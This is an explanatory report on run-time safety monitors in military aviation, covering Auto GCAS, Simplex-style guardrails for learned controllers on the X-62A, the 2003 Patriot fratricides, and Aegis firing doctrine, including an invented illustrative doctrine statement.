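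A real recovery provides a rough check on the formula. In March 2021 an F-22, a newer fighter with its own version of Auto GCAS, was diving at 42° and about 800 mph (358 m/s) when the system took over at 4,520 feet above the Pacific. The jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. It lost 2,790 feet (850 metres), compared with the 837 metres the formula gives for a 5 g pull-up with no delay. The match is partly luck, because a delay of half a second at that angle and speed would add another 120 metres. The jet therefore probably pulled harder than 5 g or slowed down during the recovery.

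### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority, with preventing collisions with the ground last. First, the system must do no harm, meaning it must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

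This order makes sense for a system that pilots can switch off. If it pulled up during an attack run with no collision coming, pilots would soon learn to distrust it, and a disabled system protects nobody. Engineers therefore test for unwanted activations as well as missed ones. In June 2019 a test pilot flew an F-35C at low level through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false collision warnings, as DVIDS's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* reports. (DVIDS is the US military's media service.)

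The second priority explains why the system waits so long. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. The late trigger also limits complacency, because a pilot who relied on the system for routine pull-ups would find every one frighteningly late.

A conscious pilot can override Auto GCAS. The system enforces its limit in flight, but this depends partly on procedure, because pilots have to make sure that it is on. According to Edwards AFB, the Californian air base where the Air Force tested the system, the squadron of the student rescued in 2016 briefs its pilots on Auto GCAS and has them confirm on a checklist that it is switched on.

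### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures, as minimums, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. The Air Force's count is slightly lower, at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, according to AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

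Counting a save means judging what would have happened otherwise, and experts can disagree. In December 2016 an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico did not realise that he was descending at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, less than ten seconds from the water at that rate, and he recovered the aircraft himself. The Air Force Safety Center counted this as a save, but Lockheed Martin, following the view of another Pentagon safety office, did not. Popular Science found that the two sides also disagreed about the March 2021 dive and agreed on only one of three F-22 incidents. Such cases are hard to judge partly because the F-22 uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot, a "line in the sky", rather than a floor that follows the terrain, as the F-16 does, so an F-22 that crosses its line may still have plenty of room to recover.

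AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash. Confirming that figure would require a count of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway, in addition to the twelve saves. The flight tests are better evidence of reliability. Airman Magazine reports that by autumn 2010 testers had flown 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the calculation used earlier for the survey boat would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.18% of recoveries fail in similar conditions.

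### The Simplex architecture and its switching condition

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, with a human pilot as the complex controller that the monitor watches. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the monitor need not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can use the same arrangement with a neural network as the controller.

The classic form is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller, which has not been fully verified, with a simpler, verified backup. A switch passes the first controller's commands through until safety is at risk, then gives control to the backup.

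The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because a monitor that waits until the system is about to violate a constraint switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car has not hit the wall, so it has violated no constraint, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all the states that violate no constraint, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can still avoid a violation.

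Engineers can test whether a state is safe by simulating the backup from that state. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the condition in a form that fits Auto GCAS well. Let x be the aircraft's present state and x(θ) the state it would reach θ seconds from now if the backup took over immediately. Let h be the clearance above the terrain minus a buffer, and let h_b be zero or more only in states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as a steady climb above all nearby ground. The safety margin is then

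M(x) = min{ h_b(x(T)), the lowest value of h(x(θ)) for θ from 0 to T }.

If M is zero or more, the backup can avoid the ground for the next T seconds and finish in a state that it can maintain. The switch has to act before M falls below zero. In the 30° dive, with the one-second delay and a 30-metre buffer, a recovery from 400 metres above flat ground would bottom out at about 62 metres, which leaves a margin of 32 metres above the buffer. The aircraft is sinking at 125 metres per second, so the pilot has about a quarter of a second left before the system must take over.

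The safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre as well as on the danger. If a damaged jet could pull only 4 g, the pull-up in this example would take 285 metres instead of 213, and a monitor still set for 5 g would act too late. AFRL's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT)* points out that a cargo aircraft cannot simply climb over all nearby terrain. Engineers therefore cannot copy the fighter's manoeuvre, and a cargo aircraft would probably need an escape that includes a turn.

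Run-time assurance appeals to regulators and developers because the safety argument doesn't depend on how well the main controller performs. Engineers can retrain a neural-network controller every week without verifying the monitor and backup again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee comes from a mathematical model and lapses if the real aircraft departs significantly from it. They also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

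ASTM International, a standards body, has turned the approach into a recommended practice for aircraft, F3269, whose current version, F3269-21, dates from 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes that version and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. It also describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

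### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has applied this idea to the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at its Test Pilot School. In 2022 the aircraft received hardware and software that let it run machine-learning models, but its core protection stayed the same. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes this protection as a set of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits.

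Within those limits, learned controllers flew dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards AFB reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Changing that much code between flights would be reckless if safety depended on the new code alone.

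Safety pilots on board could disengage the system with a switch, but DVIDS reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that the learned controller flies well or that the automatic trips catch its mistakes before the pilot needs to act.

One way to separate the two is to test the safety layer with a controller of known behaviour. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, includes runs in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network. Testers can then check collision avoidance and the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. To simplify the test, the aircraft stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which removes the risk of hitting terrain, and no adversary interferes.

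Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of switch on the X-62A. Their software, Guardrails, blends the incoming command with the backup manoeuvre:

command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot notices nothing, and it rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on g, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them.

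A human flew all 14 scenarios, so they do not show how Guardrails would perform with a learned controller. The mathematics does not depend on where the command comes from, but a neural network can change its commands faster and more erratically than a human pilot can. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a similar safety filter to a neural network controller, but only in simulation.

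More recently, Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions, then flew them on the X-62A with monitors that assess how closely their real performance matches the simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). A mismatch could warn engineers that the aircraft has left its tested conditions before it crosses any of the 200 limits.

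### What the monitor costs

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends run-time assurance, a "wrapper" of predictable software around the autonomy under test. Testers can try riskier behaviour because the wrapper can be relied on to stop it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has built one, a "watchdog" called TACE, which intervenes if a vehicle violates predefined constraints (Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*).

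According to the guidebook, monitoring makes the whole system more complex, takes computing power and can slow the monitored software. The monitor must itself be verified and validated. The most serious drawback is that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time.

Auto GCAS can work with few variables because the ground doesn't move. To map its boundary roughly, an engineer might choose ten values each for speed, dive angle and height, and check the 1,000 combinations. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude that must stay 30 metres apart. Each aircraft has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, which makes eight variables, and ten values of each give 100 million combinations. If the aircraft can also climb, there are twelve variables and a trillion combinations.

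Simulating the backup from the present state avoids mapping the whole boundary, since the computer has to follow only one path at a time. However, if the chosen backup would fail but another manoeuvre would succeed, the monitor still treats the state as unsafe and intervenes earlier than necessary. Designers can prevent some of these early interventions by adding more backups, but each one must be verified and takes time to simulate.

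### Why terrain clearance is easier to monitor than a target's identity

Automatic ground collision avoidance relies on properties of terrain clearance that target identity lacks, so a monitor meant to stop a weapon from attacking the wrong target could not work the same way. The aircraft can measure its height and position with instruments that do not depend on the pilot's judgement, then compare them with a map made in advance. The monitor can use physics to predict where the aircraft will be in five seconds. Clearance also shrinks continuously, so the monitor can detect the limit approaching.

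No instrument measures whether a vehicle is hostile. The weapon infers that from radar returns, images or behaviour, and a monitor would have to infer it too. If the monitor's classifier were reliable enough to overrule the weapon's, engineers would use it to choose the targets. A second, independent sensor can catch some errors, but it has its own error rate. An enemy can also try to deceive both sensors, a problem that ground collision avoidance does not have with terrain.

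Some limits on a weapon resemble terrain clearance. A monitor can check that the weapon is inside a permitted area, within its time limit and pointing away from a protected site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends such checks from immediate collisions to whole plans, testing whether a command still lets a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks restrict where and when a weapon can make a mistake, but it can still attack the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area.

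Engineers can also estimate at run time how far to trust a classifier. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for the object detector in a self-parking car. It uses hazard analysis to find conditions that could make the detector fail, such as fog, rain and poor light. A Bayesian network, which models how probabilities depend on one another, combines measurements of those conditions with evidence about the detector and its training data. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and gives a variance to show how uncertain that estimate is.

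Such a score is useful, but much weaker than a clearance in metres. A score of 95% means that the detector should be right in about 95 of 100 similar cases, but it doesn't show which cases the detector will get wrong. The score also may not fall when an enemy paints a decoy, because the fog and the light haven't changed.

The limits behind the score can also be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulation data to refine the car's permitted conditions automatically. If their fog variable means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, one of the resulting rules permits fast driving in heavy rain only when visibility is below about 2.6 km. That would be backwards, probably because of a quirk in the simulated cases.

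Even an accurate score is useful only if it can trigger a safe action. If a parking car's detector appears unreliable, the car can stop, much as an F-16 can pull up. An air-defence crew watching an unidentified object approach at high speed has no such action, because holding fire is safe if the object is a friendly aircraft but may be fatal if it is a missile.

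## The Patriot fratricides of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Both shootdowns were fratricides, attacks by a force on its own side or allies. Both began when Patriot's software wrongly classified a track as a missile.

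### How Patriot's two modes divide the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a track and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions). The classification depends partly on the object's flight profile and partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

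The crew's next step depends on the mode. The table follows *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had by then worked on Army air defences for more than 35 years.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify the object | Radar and software | Radar and software |
| Decide whether to fire | An operator must authorise the launch | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
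| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | An operator can abort the missile in flight |

An operator can prevent a launch in either mode, but if the operator hesitates, a battery in automatic mode will fire, while one in semi-automatic mode will not.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where friendly aircraft fly and misclassification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army trusted the mode after the war. In the terms used for the survey boat, the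 Army had expanded the authorised conditions based on one war.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

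The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the descending Tornado. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

The software's criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

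Identification failed on both sides. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder successfully before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. Mode 1 would not have helped either if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the inquiry still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

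The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base, on a route that planners had drawn up without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

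If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the British inquiry's words. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves and Patriot's firing doctrine among the causes.

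### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a second chance to check the track. Aircrews were also nervous about the Patriots. Two days after the first shootdown, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

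On 2 April, White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot operators near Karbala launched two missiles at what they believed was an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which accepted the report and designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the other, and the command centre then ordered the launch.

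Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Either the director did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

The versions may differ less than they appear to. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary as stating that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that staff violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The article is a weak source because it is an unofficial rewrite of a news report, but the wording it quotes fits Hawley's account at least as well as it fits a plain order to fire. Neither version gives the time the operators had, but an incoming ballistic missile would have left them very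 little.

Hawley and Central Command also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false track, with no object where the software showed one. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, found White's aircraft while searching for a ballistic missile. On this account, the crew may not have known that they had engaged an aircraft.

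Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that the cause may have been a "ghost" target, which two similar radars can generate when they track the same aircraft. A radar works out distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it mistakes the echo of its neighbour's pulse for its own, it will get the distance wrong. Suppose two radars stand side by side and the second sends its pulse 100 microseconds after the first. Light travels 30 km in that time, or 15 km each way, so the first radar would show a target 15 km beyond the aircraft. If the gap between the pulses then changed by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would appear to move at 1.5 km per second, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile.

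*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also attributes this shootdown to ghost tracks from Patriot radars operating close together. If so, the second battery's report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the same interference could have produced both false tracks. Patriot had already produced false detections in the 1991 war, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

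### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, compared with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. With about 60 batteries deployed, it estimated that Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could lead to a fratricide.

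The effect on a crew's decision is easy to calculate. Suppose that the software recognises all nine real missiles and misclassifies friendly sorties at some fixed rate:

| Chance of misclassifying a friendly sortie | False missile alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of missile alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Software that correctly identifies 999 of every 1,000 aircraft would therefore give a crew mostly false alarms. In heavy raids, each with 200 enemy missiles and only 100 friendly sorties, the same software would produce one false alarm every ten raids, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would almost always be right. The operators' trust in the software suited a war with raids like these. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic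 way in which crews ran Patriot, but that it was a poor match for Iraq.

Of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war, two were fratricides, or 18%. (*Machine Failing* gives 25%, because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) To expect no more than one friendly shootdown in ten wars of this size, the Army would need a shootdown rate below 1 in 410,000 sorties. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence, by the method used for the survey boat, would take about 1.2 million friendly sorties without an error, which is more than any exercise includes.

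Designers can instead combine several safeguards that are each much less reliable than that, as long as they fail independently. Patriot's safeguards did not, because its software counted the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that a track was a missile. The Tornado's dead transponder therefore removed one safeguard and weakened another. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding safe return corridors for aircraft, which work without a transponder.

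It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. Any restriction that would have saved the two aircraft has to be weighed against its possible effect on those engagements.

### What the crews had practised

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the answer, was not surprised by the shootdowns because he had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. By his account, a senior investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything.

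Hawley's team found two main causes, which he describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One was "undisciplined automation": designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the system and override its errors. The other was that crews relied on the automation too much. Psychologists call the operators' role supervisory control, and Hawley considers people very poor at it, partly because of the automation complacency described earlier. He adds that operators who have been watching passively need time to understand the situation before they can usefully step in.

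The Army had made this worse after 1991 by reducing both the experience of its crews and their training. The remaining training was mostly drills, which the Army's board of inquiry criticised as a substitute for critical thinking. A drill teaches a crew to respond to the missile symbol quickly and in the right order, which helps when the symbol is correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained by this standard, but they had practised on generic threats and had little practice at recognising false alarms. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. US law had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and he complains that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

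According to Hawley, operators have to learn how the software classifies tracks and how its logic determines what the system will do. The tactical director's order on 2 April shows why they need to understand that logic. They must also learn when to trust the system and when to scrutinize a track more closely, which he thinks they can do only by working through difficult cases. Duty will not provide enough of these, because at two fatal errors in 41,000 sorties, most operators could serve a whole war without seeing one. Instructors therefore have to create ambiguous tracks in simulators, but the extreme situations in which crews most need to intervene are hard to simulate.

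Reaching even "journeyman" level, meaning competent but not yet expert, takes several years of full-time effort, according to research he cites. The Army's personnel system tends to move operators to other jobs before then.

His team tested a different kind of course, based on deliberate practice, with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Trainees worked repeatedly on tasks just beyond their ability while experts corrected them. He reports good results but no scores, and his own team designed the trial, so it is only modest evidence that the method would have changed the decisions in 2003. The Army later let units buy the additional training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

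### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, made the first change by withdrawing their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed the risk of another mistaken self-defence shot, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. He thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

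Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This separates preparing to fire from firing, which the order on 2 April had combined. The Army also added more oversight to the decisions before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

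It did not substantially lengthen the training. After an operational test of an upgraded Patriot, the Pentagon's director of testing, Michael Gilmore, found that the system required a level of expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard", Armed Forces Journal reported in 2011. In 2017 Hawley wrote that crews testing new software were still making the same kinds of errors as in 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

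### Were the faults mainly technical?

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. They followed a "waterfall" process, in which each stage is finished before the next begins and soldiers try the system only near the end, when changing its basic design is too expensive. Operators and pilots already knew about most of the IFF problems. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. According to the study, more experienced crews probably would not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

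Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, raised a similar suspicion within weeks of the shootdowns. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes him as calling the radar "excellent" and well able to distinguish an aircraft from a missile. But he questioned whether the software used the radar's data properly.

Hawley accepts much of this. He also criticises the waterfall process, and his team traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. The remaining disagreement is over how much a better crew could have done with the system it had. One way to test this is to ask which changes would have stopped each launch. The answers below are judgements based on the investigations, and those for the F/A-18 assume that the track was a ghost.

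| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF | Yes, according to the British inquiry | Probably not, because a ghost cannot reply and White's aircraft was elsewhere |
| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No, because the software reported a ballistic missile |
| Full connection to headquarters | Quite likely | No, because headquarters shared the error and reinforced it |
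| Explicit consent before each launch | Doubtful, because the crew believed the symbol | Possibly, because the order to get ready would not have fired a missile |
| Crew practised in false alarms | Possibly, if they had waited | Possibly, if the director had understood the mode or doubted the track |

The technical explanation is stronger for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. Working equipment would very likely have saved the Tornado, whereas a more sceptical crew would still have had no reply from the aircraft and no wider radar picture to check the symbol against. If the missile had been real, waiting for its path to change could have killed them. In the F/A-18 case, a technical fault created the track, but an operator who understood the automatic mode could have kept the launchers on standby while someone checked it.

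The Army's doctrine was also at fault under either explanation. The testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the crew, who had one minute to decide, did not. The doctrine could have included that warning and an instruction to doubt a lone missile symbol when many friendly aircraft were flying, but its instruction was to engage early.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

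Friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes Central Command as saying that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026).

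Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets after they appeared on local radar. If so, the incident was an air-to-air fratricide and is no evidence about Patriot or its crews, even though the phrase "air defenses" suggests missiles fired from the ground and Kuwait's were an obvious possible cause. Central Command said it was investigating the cause.

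The US Navy has published much more about a recent surface-to-air case. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment led to the mistake.

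## Aegis and the rules its crews program

The *Gettysburg* fires its missiles through Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar to its weapons. The US Navy introduced Aegis in 1983 and by 2018 had installed it on more than 80 ships. Like Patriot, it can shoot without a further human decision. The two systems differ mainly in who writes the rules. In 2003 a Patriot crew could choose among a handful of modes, but programmers had decided years earlier how the software would behave in each. An Aegis crew writes rules for its own deployment, and the captain decides when to switch them on.

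The Navy calls such a rule a doctrine statement, or just "doctrine", which can be confused with the published principles of the same name. According to *Fire Control Systems*, an undated Navy training text, doctrine statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". A firing statement specifies the criteria a radar track must meet, such as its speed, altitude, bearing, range and reply to an IFF query, and the response the system may then make. Crews also use doctrine statements to control the radar.

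### From manual to Auto-Special

Paul Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, for *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons. He watched the centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, take a team through mock engagements in each of the four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
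| Manual | Tracks the object | Direct the whole engagement | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile can launch | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Nothing, though a person can stop it | A few heartbeats |

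Despite its name, Auto SM still requires a person to act before the ship fires. A crew can also use two or three modes at once, for example Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Persian Gulf for months with no doctrine active. He thinks manual control works well against one or two threats. But only ten or twelve people stand watch in a ship's control room, and they may be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at patrol boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. Crews write "saturation" doctrine statements for that situation and "non-saturation" statements for times when they can consider each track carefully. Galluch would group the saturation statements so that one button activated them all.

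In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre disagrees with people who cite Auto-Special as proof that navies already use fully autonomous weapons, because an Aegis crew is on board to supervise the system and turn it off. He argues that the equivalent of an unsupervised weapon would be a ship set to Auto-Special, pointed at enemy territory and abandoned by its crew.

### An invented statement

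The statement below is invented, and none of its numbers comes from a real ship. It would make Aegis fire two missiles, without waiting for consent, at any track that meets all six criteria.

| Criterion | Limit in the statement | Anti-ship missile | Friendly fighter returning to its carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 15 nautical miles or less | 12 | 12 |
| Bearing from the ship | 020° to 110° | 065° | 070° |
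| Altitude | 500 feet or less | 50 | 1,200 |
| Speed | 450 knots or more | 560 | 300 |
| Closest approach to the ship on its present course | 2 nautical miles or less | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| IFF | No valid friendly reply in the last 10 seconds | No reply | Valid reply |
| **Result** | Auto-Special, two missiles | Meets all six, so Aegis fires | Meets three, so Aegis holds fire |

The missile will reach the ship in 77 seconds. A manual engagement would take much of that time, so the crew could probably deal with one such missile by hand but not four. The fighter doesn't meet the rule's criteria for altitude, speed or IFF, so it would still be safe if its transponder stopped working.

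Now suppose intelligence officers warn of slow drones and missiles that dive from above. The captain raises the altitude limit to 5,000 feet and lowers the speed limit to 100 knots. Both changes are sensible, but the fighter now meets five of the six criteria, and only its IFF reply protects it. If the ship's IFF equipment then fails, every friendly aircraft approaching through that sector loses its protection at the same moment, because the computer cannot tell a friend whose reply the ship failed to receive from an enemy that sent none.

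### Approval, rehearsal and the firing key

Months before a ship deploys, its doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, starts drafting the statements based on the expected missions and the intelligence on the region. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific might need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles pose different threats. The captain approves the statements and is the only person who can activate them, unless the captain delegates that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the control room. An old Navy course slide, published by the Federation of American Scientists, advises captains to state in their battle orders how much latitude this officer has to release weapons.

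When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates the statements with the weapons disabled to check whether any local traffic would make Aegis fire. A hardware control called the Fire Inhibit Switch prevents any launch by keeping voltage from the weapons until someone inserts a key and turns it from red to green. The switch is also useful in combat. In Galluch's Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered the shot, then turned it back as soon as the missiles had launched. In a final run, the team destroyed a missile in mid-flight to show that they could still change their minds. Scharre at first felt cheated because the crew clearly did not trust the automation, but he then realised that their distrust was intentional.

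The method used earlier for the survey boat can quantify the limits of rehearsal. If 1,000 tracks pass during the trial and none meets the criteria, the crew can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar tracks would, which still allows for about three false matches in the next thousand. In practice the crew learns more than this, because it can see how close each harmless track came to meeting the criteria. But the trial only covers peacetime traffic, with the equipment in the condition it was in that week. Scharre himself cautions that a wartime environment will differ from anything the crew has rehearsed.

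### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator detected a military IFF code and reported an F-14 fighter. The airliner never sent that code. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the operator had to manually adjust the distance at which the equipment picked up replies.

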